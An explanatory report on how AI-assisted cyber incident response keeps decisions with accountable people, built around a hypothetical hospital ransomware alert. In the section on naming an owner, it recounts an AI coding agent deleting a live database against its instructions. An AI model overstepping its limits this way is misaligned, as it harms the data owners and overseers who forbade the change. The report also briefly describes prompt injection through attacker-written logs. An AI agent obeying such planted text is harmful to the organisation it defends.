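# Human authority in AI-assisted cyber incident response: what to speed up and what a person must decide

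## How decisions are made during a cyber incident

Cyber incident response means finding an attack on an organisation's computer systems, working out how far it has gone, stopping it and restoring what it damaged. Much of this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors those systems. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay an outside company to run one. Software has done part of the work for years, but AI systems can now do much more, including choosing a response and carrying it out within seconds. Organisations therefore have to settle which decisions they are willing to hand over.

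At 02:10 on a Saturday, monitoring software at a hypothetical hospital group reports mass file changes on the patient-records server and one accounts workstation. The cause could be ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. It could also be a new backup program that nobody told the security team about. Leaving the server connected may lose the patient records if the cause is ransomware, but isolating it (cutting it off the network) would block access to them without any benefit if the cause is the backup program.

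### One alert, from detection to reporting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general guide to incident response, SP 800-61. The 2012 version described response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The current third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses six functions instead. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Nelson and colleagues say they changed the model because incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot wait until an incident is over to learn from it. They leave organisations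 free to use whichever model suits them.

Detection starts with logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and raises an alert, a notice of a possible attack, when something looks unusual. The platform can only work with the logs it receives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and so has a blind spot on the other two.

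Next comes triage: sorting alerts into those to investigate, those to act on and those to close. Nelson and colleagues recommend a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, then an estimate of how severe and how urgent it is. An event, in their terms, is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. For an incident they borrow the definition in US law, which covers anything that, "without lawful authority", puts data or computer systems at risk of exposure, corruption or loss of access, or is about to do so. The hospital has certainly had an event. Whether it has an incident depends largely on who is changing the files and with what permission, and the file changes alone may look much the same in either case. (An unannounced backup program might still break the hospital's own security policies, which the definition also covers, but nobody would isolate a server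 over that.)

In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) says enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace, and reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The number of alerts must vary a great deal with the size of the organisation, but the pressure to sort them quickly is general. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents rather than handle them first-come, first-served, using factors such as how critical the affected machine is, how the incident affects operations and data, and how recoverable the damage would be. Almost any such ranking would put the patient-records server first.

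Investigators then have to establish the sequence of events, the machines involved and the root cause. At the hospital, an analyst would ask which program is changing the files, whose account started it, whether the changed files still open, and whether anyone in IT scheduled a backup for that night. They would also look for the same signs on other machines. Nelson and colleagues warn that teams who skip this search, or do it superficially, may underestimate the incident and unknowingly let it continue elsewhere.

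Someone must then choose a response. The hospital could isolate both machines, isolate only the workstation, or wait a few minutes for better evidence. Each option has drawbacks. Watching an attacker for longer, for instance, yields more evidence but delays the return to normal operations and gives the attacker time to reach other systems. SOC staff make many of these choices themselves. For high-impact actions, such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service, Nelson and colleagues note that the organisation's leadership may hold the authority. The decision owner is the named person who has the authority to make a given response decision and answers for its results.

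Containment stops an attack from spreading, for example by cutting a computer off the network or disabling an account. Staff may then need to delete malware and close the hole the attacker used to get in, a step NIST calls eradication. During recovery, they restore systems, ideally from backups already checked for signs of compromise, and bring essential services back in the right order. Recovery can begin before the response ends.

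Reporting continues throughout the incident. Responders keep senior leaders up to date, the organisation notifies regulators and affected people where the law requires it, and someone has to deal with the press. When recovery ends, the team writes an after-action report covering the incident, the response and the lessons.

### Establishing, deciding and carrying out

These stages involve three kinds of work that are easy to confuse, and the distinction matters once software can do some of them. Detection and investigation mostly establish what happened, choosing a response means deciding what to do, and containment and recovery carry out that decision. Triage includes both of the first two kinds, because an analyst who closes an alert has reached a finding and decided to do nothing.

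A finding about the likely cause is not enough to decide whether to isolate the server, because the decision also depends on how much harm each choice could do. Suppose that isolation does harm *C* whatever the cause, because staff lose access to records either way, and that it fully prevents a loss *L* if the cause is ransomware. If *p* is the probability of ransomware, isolation is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the hospital thinks that losing the records would be ten times as bad as a night without access to them, it should isolate the server once the chance of ransomware passes one in ten, even though the backup program would still be a much more likely explanation. If a night without access would put patients in intensive care at risk, *C* is larger, and the chance of ransomware would have to be higher to justify isolation.

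Better evidence improves the estimate of *p* and may also help estimate *C* and *L*, for example by showing which wards are using the system at that moment. But nobody can determine from a log how much one kind of harm to patients should count against another. The real choice is also more complicated than the formula, because the hospital can wait, gather evidence and decide again, though files may keep disappearing in the meantime.

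### From playbooks to AI agents

Before language models, automation in a SOC mostly meant playbooks, which are prewritten sequences of response steps. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can run all or part of a playbook when a specified kind of event occurs. It might quarantine a machine, block some network traffic or revoke a user's credentials. A simple ransomware playbook might isolate any machine on which one program changes thousands of files within a minute, disable the account that started the program, and call the analyst on duty.

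This approach is fast, and ASD's ACSC notes that it lets a defender match the speed of attackers who use automated techniques themselves. It is also predictable, because people wrote the steps beforehand and can read and test them. Its weakness is that the steps run on anything that fits the trigger. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured or poorly maintained SOAR platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate the source and disrupt services. The hospital's backup program is an example. The playbook above would cut off the patient-records server whichever explanation was true, unless its author had added a step that checks for newly installed backup software. Partly for this reason, ASD's ACSC considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team or an established SIEM. It also recommends involving lawyers or risk specialists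 as well as engineers in choosing what to automate.

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools and take actions towards a goal, as well as give advice. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the 2026 guidance for security leaders from ASD's ACSC, lists what agents may add during a response. They can assemble alerts, logs and forensic traces into a coherent explanation of the incident. They can also propose containment for uncertain cases, run several playbooks in parallel across simultaneous incidents, and work out recovery sequences for incidents that no existing playbook covers. At the hospital, an agent could identify the program, search the IT department's change records for it, and test whether the altered files still open, all before the analyst on duty had logged in.

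The bigger change is that an agent can choose a response during the incident, possibly one that nobody at the hospital has considered. With a playbook, a person chose the response weeks or months earlier, and the software applies it. An agent can also go wrong in ways that a playbook cannot. ASD's ACSC mentions invented or misleading outputs, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the AI system treats as an instruction. An incident response agent is exposed to prompt injection because it has to read logs and files that an attacker may have written.

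Governments have so far advised caution. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom ask organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to consider whether a lower-risk solution would do for repetitive tasks. In its summary of that guidance, ASD's ACSC (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. Isolating a patient-records server hardly seems low-risk, but reading its logs might be, with suitable limits on what else the agent can access.

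### Where the person stands

People in the field distinguish three levels of human control over automated actions. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. For example, the hospital's software recommends isolating the server and waits for approval. A person on the loop supervises actions as they run and can stop them. A person out of the loop learns of actions afterwards, perhaps from a message at 02:11 that the server is already offline. A person overrides a machine by rejecting, changing or stopping an action it proposes or is taking.

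The terms are useful but leave a lot out. Software can isolate a server in seconds, so a supervisor on the loop may only be able to reverse the isolation afterwards, not stop it. A person in the loop may also be asked to approve an action without the evidence needed to judge it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In incident response, the first two stages correspond to establishing what happened, and the last two to deciding on a response and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, whereas older scales placed a whole system on a single line from manual to automatic, as if more automation always meant less human control.

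| Stage | The task at the hospital | With little automation | With a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting file, login and program records | An analyst logs in to each machine and copies its records | Software gathers records from every machine continuously |
| Analysing it | Judging whether the cause is ransomware or a backup program | An analyst compares the records by hand | An AI system compares them and estimates the likelihood of each cause |
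| Deciding | Choosing whether to isolate the server, the workstation, both or neither | The decision owner weighs the options | Software selects an option without asking |
| Acting | Cutting the chosen machines off the network | An engineer changes the network settings | Software changes them in seconds |

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that combines fixed rules, a language model and human approval. It was designed for educational networks, where blocking one address may cut off many legitimate users. Fixed rules set the severity of each alert and select the playbook. A language model then explains the alert and suggests investigation steps, but it cannot change the severity, approve a response or access the firewall. Medium-risk cases wait for an administrator's approval,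 and a separate component carries out approved actions. The system records approval and execution separately, because a firewall error can prevent an approved action from taking effect. In 30 laboratory measurements, processing took about 33 seconds on average, counted from when a simulated alert was already in storage. These measurements do not show how often real alerts are correct.

High-risk alerts in this prototype may go straight to containment without approval if policy and safety checks allow it. This makes sense if risk means the danger from the attack, since the worst attacks leave the least time, but the response can also be dangerous. Mass file changes on a patient-records server would probably rank as high-risk, yet isolating that server by mistake would harm the hospital more than isolating any other machine. Huynh and colleagues partly address this problem with a list of protected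 addresses, which the system checks early on and again immediately before it acts, but a person still has to decide what goes on the list.

The stages are also less separate in practice than in the table. If an AI system summarizes the hospital's alert without mentioning a possible backup program, the decision owner will almost certainly isolate the server, so the analysis will have effectively determined the decision.

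### The principle and the doubt about it

This report examines the principle that AI should shorten the path from evidence to a well-formed decision without removing the accountable person. ASD's ACSC takes a similar position. It asks organisations to keep people accountable for security outcomes, to require human approval for high-impact actions, and to allow autonomous action only where it is narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible, meaning that someone can undo it before the harm becomes serious. The best reason for the principle is that a decision such as the hospital's is a choice between harms to patients. Evidence alone cannot settle that choice, and patients are entitled to have it made by someone with the authority to do so. The most serious doubt is whether a person can really exercise that authority at 02:10 on a Saturday. Some attacks may move too fast for a phone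 call, and if software handles all the easy cases, the decision owner will be out of practice when a hard one arrives and inclined to accept whatever the machine recommends. Bainbridge (1983), writing about control systems long before these tools existed, called it an irony that the more advanced such a system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. If the owner can only confirm the recommendation, the approval step delays the response without adding judgement, and a well-tested automatic rule might protect the hospital's patients better.

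## Name the decision owner and the decisions the law gives to people

Suppose the hospital's on-call list names the duty IT manager as the person who decides whether to isolate the patient-records server. The hospital has to arrange several things beforehand if that manager is to do more than confirm the software's recommendation. The manager needs the authority to decide. If the chief executive expects a phone call before anyone takes patient records offline, the chief executive is the decision owner and the IT manager is only passing messages. The manager also needs information about both the attack and the wards, enough competence to question the analysis, and time to do so while the choice still matters. The manager should also expect to explain the decision afterwards to someone who can act on a poor explanation.

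Few people have all of this. An analyst may understand the evidence best but have no authority to interrupt patient care. The medical director has that authority and knows which patients depend on the records, but probably cannot tell ransomware from a backup program. The hospital can therefore have the analyst estimate *p* in the earlier formula, the probability of ransomware, and have clinical staff estimate *C*, the harm that isolation would do. It still needs one person to make the decision, because if two people each believe the other is deciding, the server will stay connected by default.

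### Operators, supervisors and accountable owners

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) separates three human roles that discussions of oversight often treat as one. An operator approves or carries out individual actions. A supervisor watches a whole class of actions while software carries them out, adjusts their limits within an agreed policy, can stop them, and checks a sample afterwards. An accountable owner decides which classes of action may run automatically, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the results, including those of actions that no person saw.

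At the hospital, the IT manager who approves isolating the server at 02:10 is an operator. Suppose the hospital also lets software isolate ordinary office workstations without human approval. The SOC shift lead, who watches those isolations and can reverse them, is a supervisor. The chief operating officer, who agreed to automatic isolation for workstations but refused it for the patient-records server, is the accountable owner. Each is the decision owner for a different decision.

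The distinction matters most after a mistake. If software wrongly isolates a workstation in the pharmacy, nobody will have approved that particular isolation. The chief operating officer is accountable for having allowed isolations of that kind, and the shift lead is accountable for whether they noticed this one and reversed it in reasonable time.

Ghanem sorts most actions into levels of autonomy but leaves some decisions to people however well the automation performs. People decide whether to change what a system is required to do, change the limits on automatic actions, accept the remaining risk, retrain or replace a model, disable a security control, or sign off an incident. Most of these decisions can wait until the next working day. But an attacker can gain a lot if a control is disabled during an incident, so the hospital needs someone it can reach at night who is able to refuse to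 disable one.

He also wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. At the hospital, this would rule out the head of the SOC if the SOC runs the response agent. A small organisation may have nobody outside that team who understands the system. It might then do better with an informed owner and an occasional outside reviewer than with an independent owner who approves everything without understanding it.

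### Deputies and outside providers

The primary owner of a decision will sometimes be asleep or on a plane, so each kind of urgent decision needs an on-call deputy with the same authority throughout the shift. If the deputy still needs the owner's agreement, the decision has to wait until the owner can be reached. The table gives one possible allocation for the hospital, assuming an outside company runs its SOC at night. It lists posts, so the rota has to give a name and phone number for each one every night.

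| Decision | Primary owner | On-call deputy | The provider's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office workstation | Provider's shift lead | Provider's senior analyst | Decides, acts and tells the hospital |
| Isolate the patient-records server | Hospital's duty IT manager | Second manager on the IT rota | Supplies evidence and a recommendation, then acts on instruction |
| Disconnect the whole hospital from the internet | Chief executive | Executive on call | The same |
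| Notify regulators | Head of compliance | Duty lawyer | Supplies the facts and the times |
| Change what software may do without asking | Chief operating officer | None, because the change can wait | May propose a change |

The hospital also needs a rule for passing a decision to someone else. For example, if the IT manager has not answered within five minutes, the decision passes to the deputy and the SOC records the time. Five minutes may be far too long for some attacks. The hospital should also decide beforehand whether the server stays connected or goes offline if neither person answers. The chief operating officer should make that choice, because it is a policy that will apply when nobody is available to make an exception.

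An outside provider complicates this because it knows a lot about attacks but little about the hospital. Its analysts may have seen the same malware at three other customers that week, which makes them good judges of *p*, but they cannot see that a ward has just admitted six patients whose records are on the server. They may also lean towards isolation, because a provider will probably lose the contract if it lets ransomware run, but may only get a complaint if it isolates a server unnecessarily. These are reasons to let the provider act alone on workstations and to leave decisions about the server to the hospital.

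The contract should state which actions the provider may take on its own authority, whom it must call about the others, and what evidence it must keep. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a clause proposed for US government contracts for AI capabilities that would require contractors to preserve logs, forensic images and other traces for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A hospital could ask for a similar clause. Without such records, it cannot tell whether the provider's analyst, the provider's AI agent or its own IT manager made an important decision.

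### Why the owner should be a person

Ghanem argues that even after machines have taken over everything they can do well, people still decide what a system is for, answer for what it does, and keep the power to stop it.

The argument about purpose starts from the fact that every automated check compares something with a stated requirement. Software can follow the earlier ransomware playbook perfectly even when the playbook is wrong for a server that intensive care depends on. A compliance test won't reveal this problem, because the software did comply. Ghanem argues that whoever the system serves is entitled to decide what the requirement should be, even though they may get it wrong.

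He points out that current governance rules assign responsibility to a natural or legal person, never to the AI system. He adds that people make a choice more carefully when they expect to justify it. He concedes that if a country allocated responsibility differently, someone would have to make the argument again. Because a "legal person" can also be a company, this part of the argument does not by itself lead to a named individual, and the organisation must name one itself.

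The power to halt matters because attackers may corrupt the AI model. That would also corrupt every check that relies on the model, and only a control outside it would still work. Ghanem allows a simple, fixed program to trigger the halt, as long as someone owns the decision to trust that program and set its thresholds.

He identifies the strongest objection to his own position himself. Security needs an independent check on what the AI system does, and an independent check need not be a human one. The arithmetic behind the objection comes from research on software reliability. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the AI system misjudges an alert of kind *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that a checker fails to notice. If the two go wrong independently on any given kind of alert, the share of all alerts on which an error gets through is

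E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all alerts and Cov, the covariance, is positive when both tend to fail on the same kinds of alert. (Ghanem writes this for programming flaws and the reviewers who look for them, but it carries over.) Suppose the system and the checker each fail on 10 per cent of alerts on average. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one error in a hundred alerts gets through. Now suppose that a fifth of alerts are hard, and that each fails on 40 per cent of the hard ones and 2.5 per cent of the rest. The averages are still 10 per cent, but errors now get through on 3.25 per cent of alerts, more than three times as many.

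Under the formula, a checker doesn't have to be human, but it must fail in different places from the system it checks. There is some evidence that machines can do this. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But different models still share many mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues tried twelve models on 224 problems, and combining five versions gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Conventional software avoids much of this problem for the faults it covers. At the hospital, a short script that compares the program changing the files with a list of approved backup software would catch the AI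 system's most likely mistake faster than the IT manager could.

People are not reliably independent either. Ghanem cites Knight and Leveson's finding that 27 programs, written separately by people, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. He also cites a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it secure. A manager who reads the machine's conclusion before the evidence will probably repeat its mistakes.

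The objection therefore seems to defeat the argument that a person must approve every action because people are uniquely good checkers. Ghanem accepts this, since none of his three functions requires anyone to approve individual actions. But the objection does not affect the point about entitlement. A second model can detect that the first one departed from hospital policy, but it has no standing to decide how much risk to intensive-care patients the policy should accept. Of the three functions, the power to halt seems to have the weakest case for being separate. Once a fixed program may halt the system, a person only has to answer for that program, which the duty to answer already covers.

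Ghanem's separation of policy from individual actions may be too sharp for incident response. His conceptual article reports no new experiment and covers the whole process of building and testing software, where there is usually time to revise a requirement. A hospital's policy might set out how to weigh a night without records against the loss of the records, but not cover a night when a neighbouring hospital has sent over its emergency patients. Deciding whether to isolate the server that night partly means setting the hospital's priorities, and someone with the authority to do that has to decide at 02:10. The argument therefore strongly supports a human decision where the policy doesn't cover the situation, but gives much weaker support where the policy plainly applies.

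### A named person without control

Naming an owner can also do harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator may be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched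 off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but she argues that they acted on wrong information from a control room others had designed, in a plant whose managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission recognised these wider causes but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

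The same could easily happen at the hospital. The IT manager receives an AI summary that reports mass file changes but omits the new backup program, has ninety seconds to respond, and approves the isolation. Intensive care loses access to its records for the night. The log shows the manager's approval, and investigators who look only at the log will conclude that the manager got it wrong. Managers who expect this will learn to follow the recommendation every time, because "the system advised it" is easier to defend than their own judgement if it turns out badly. The threat of blame would then remove the independent judgement that the hospital wanted its decision owner to provide.

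Ghanem would not count such a manager as oversight, because he thinks an operator who lacks the competence, information or time for a decision provides none. He proposes ways to measure whether operators have all three. The log should therefore record what the owner saw and how long they had, as well as what they chose. If the summary left out the backup program, the people who designed and approved the summary should answer for the omission.

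Ghanem also describes a 2025 incident in which responsibility fell, more sensibly, to someone who could prevent a repeat. During a trial of a coding platform, an AI agent deleted a live database although its instructions forbade changes at the time. The platform vendor's chief executive publicly took responsibility, and the company then separated development data from live data and made an agent's actions easier to undo.

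None of this excuses an owner who had the evidence and enough time to review it but did not. Senior staff can be at risk too. A chief operating officer who signs the policy on automatic isolation but has no say over the budget for testing it may be in much the same position as the IT manager.

### What European and US law assigns

Existing law on cyber incidents mostly covers who governs security and who tells the authorities or investors about an incident. It rarely specifies who may decide on response actions such as taking a server offline.

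The European Union's NIS2 directive applies, through national laws, to organisations in sectors that include energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires the management body, meaning the board or its equivalent, to approve the organisation's measures for managing cybersecurity risk and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must also take training. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. Incident handling is one of the measures, so the board of a hospital that NIS2 covers should probably approve any policy under which software may isolate machines. The board keeps this duty when the organisation hires a security provider. NIS2 also covers companies that provide managed security services, so the provider may have an incident of its own to report.

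Article 23 of the directive requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The directive does not specify which employee decides whether an incident is significant. It also does not define the moment of awareness, which matters when an AI system may have flagged the attack hours before a person read the alert. The hospital should name someone to make the decision and have them record when they made it.

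In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for companies that report to it, mostly those with publicly traded shares. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would likely consider it important. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure on finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cyber risk and what part management plays.

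The SEC rule requires the company to judge whether an incident is material and lets it choose the person or committee that decides. An AI system can help by estimating how many records an attacker copied or how long a service will be down, but deciding whether investors would care takes a judgement that the company will have to defend. The rule does not cover containment.

The EU's AI Act addresses human control more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough independently. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,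 training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions for a decision owner, and an organisation could sensibly adopt them even if the Act does not bind it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, probably does not apply to most security tools. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Crowell & Moring describe the Act as treating some "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk, but the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose. An agent that can isolate a hundred servers without being asked may therefore fall outside Article 14 if its only purpose is cybersecurity.

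This exemption has limits. It appears in a recital, which guides how the law is interpreted but does not bind as the articles do. It also covers only systems used solely for cybersecurity, which rules out a water company's system that monitors both pump pressure and network intrusions. A tool that evaluates employees' behavior to find insider threats might also count as high-risk under the separate heading on employment.

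The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation that runs such a system should check the current consolidated text for the date.

Among official texts, the six agencies' guidance on AI agents, mentioned earlier, comes closest to requiring a person's approval for containment, but it is only advice. Crowell & Moring report that it calls for human approval of high-risk actions and human review "where the cost of error is high". They expect it to influence US government purchasing, so government suppliers may see it in contracts before they see it in law.

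### Action on other people's computers

Suppose the analyst traces the attack to a server in another country, and the hospital's AI agent finds a way to log in and delete the attacker's program. Everyone in the table above has authority only over the hospital's own systems, so the hospital cannot appoint a decision owner for this server. The server's owner is probably another victim, because attackers usually work through chains of hijacked machines. Logging in without permission may be a crime whatever the motive.

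Japan has recently given this power to the state. Jxck's blog post on the new legislation, *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), notes that parliament left the existing law against unauthorised access unchanged. Parliament set out when the state may act, who may do so and what they may do, rather than letting companies strike back on their own. Operations began on 1 October 2026, according to the テレ朝NEWS television report *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026).

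*サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室), explains that only police officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may act against an attacking computer. They must have found communications or programs linked to an attack, and they must need to act urgently because serious harm to life, health or property is otherwise likely. They can then order whoever manages the computer to deal with it, or connect to it themselves and, for example, stop or delete the attack program.

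The officers need the approval of an independent commission before they act. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. If the officers have no good reason to think the computer is in Japan, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. The National Cybersecurity Office explains that the foreign ministry checks whether international law permits the action. In every case, the officers act under the command of a police chief.

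The armed forces have a similar power for the most serious attacks. The prime minister may order them to respond to a sophisticated foreign attack on government or critical infrastructure, according to Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), a summary by an expert who testified on the bill. The armed forces work alongside the police under the defence minister's command and need the same commission's approval.

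The law lets officers act without the commission's approval when there is no time to ask for it. 内閣官房's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, the bill that the government put before parliament in February 2025, gives the example of an attack in progress that threatens to seriously disrupt an important computer. Officers must notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission then checks whether the action was proper, including whether there really was no time to ask, and can recommend that the police chief responsible make changes. Its reports to parliament must include the numbers of approvals and after-the-fact notices, which show how often officers act without approval.

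The exception removes only the commission's prior approval. The officers still act under a chief's command, and the bill does not exempt them from consulting the foreign minister in an emergency. That could matter a good deal, since more than 99 per cent of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. Unless the foreign ministry can answer within minutes at any hour, consultation may use much of the time the exception was meant to save.

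The same legislation also requires software, rather than people, to filter the internet traffic that the government collects to look for attacks. To protect the privacy of communications, the software must pick out the relevant technical data, using criteria fixed when the government obtained approval, and delete the rest without anyone seeing it. People still set the criteria and inspect how the system runs. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, gives 23 November 2027 as the start date for these powers.

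## Measure how much time there is and which steps use it

Japan's emergency exception depends on whether officers have time to ask the commission. An organisation defending its own network similarly has to judge whether there is time to ask a person before each action. That depends on how quickly attackers do damage, how long the organisation takes to respond, and how much of that time is spent waiting for a person. Security companies publish plenty of figures about attackers, but an organisation has to measure its own response.

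### How fast attackers move

Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first access to a network and their move to a second machine on it. In its *Global Threat Report*, the US security software company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attackers in 2025 at 29 minutes. It calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

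Breakout matters because one infected computer is much easier to contain than several. An attacker who has reached a second machine may not have stolen or encrypted anything yet, but damage can also start before breakout. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, data began leaving the network within four minutes of the attacker getting in.

Many criminals now specialise. One group gets into a network, often through a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update, and hands its access to another that deploys ransomware. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that this makes "traditional, human-speed triage obsolete".

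The measurement does not support that conclusion. Hand-offs have become fast largely because the first group now installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, and Mandiant notes that the second group can then use it when it chooses. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of those cases, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection. It later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware, so a team that isolated the first machine within an hour might have prevented all of this.

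FIR Risk's *E81*, a briefing on incident data, reports that the fastest quarter of attacks reached data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285. An AI-assisted simulation took 25 minutes. The briefing labels the 285-minute figure "Before AI" and the 72-minute figure "With AI", but a fall over time does not show that AI caused it. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures.

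These headline figures do not include the time to encryption, which the hospital would most like to know. Encryption is also becoming a less reliable sign of extortion. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports that it appeared in 78 per cent of extortion cases in 2025, down from more than 90 per cent in earlier years. A hospital that watches only for mass file changes could miss an attacker who copies the records and threatens to publish them.

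Other attackers stay hidden for a long time. Mandiant's median dwell time, from first access to detection, was 14 days in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Help Net Security reports that even organisations that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. Faster approval would not have helped these victims before anyone noticed the intrusion. When files start changing at the hospital, the attacker may therefore have been inside for some time.

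Another group of figures covers how quickly attackers exploit software flaws, and these use several different starting points:

- Google's researchers measure from the release of a patch. Help Net Security gives their average as 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. A few flaws that attackers exploited for months before a patch existed could pull this average down a long way.
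- Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) measures from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Attackers may have used a flaw well before officials listed it.
- CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August, in its *Threat Hunting Report*, that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing code that demonstrated how.
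- FIR Risk says attackers start scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its disclosure, although scanning for a flaw is not the same as breaking in.

These times affect how quickly an organisation must patch and who may approve an emergency patch at a weekend. They are little help in estimating how long the IT manager has to decide whether to isolate a server.

### What an average or a record can justify

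Suppose ten attackers break out after 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 35, 60 and 110 minutes. These invented times average 29 minutes, the same as CrowdStrike's figure. A team that always isolates the first machine 29 minutes after the attacker gets in would be too late in seven of the ten cases, because a few slow attacks pull the average up. Real breakout times are probably skewed in the same way, since none can be less than zero but some may run to hours or days. An organisation setting a deadline therefore needs to know what share of attackers would break out before it, which an average doesn't show.

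The 27-second record shows that some attacks leave no time for a phone call. It supports letting software take a few actions that cause little disruption without waiting for a person, and designing the network so that one infected machine can reach few others. But it does not show how common such attacks are, and the record can only get shorter as CrowdStrike observes more intrusions, even if typical attackers do not speed up. An organisation that based its whole policy on the record would remove people from every decision, including those where it usually has hours. It would still respond too late to a 27-second attack if its software took five minutes to raise an alert.

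The publishers also sell products that look more attractive when attackers look faster. CrowdStrike advertises "automated protection and remediation", and SecurityBrief's *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks* (2026) notes that Google released *M-Trends* alongside new automation tools for security teams. Their figures are still useful because few others see as many intrusions, but this commercial interest is a reason to trust the measurements more than the policy advice attached to them.

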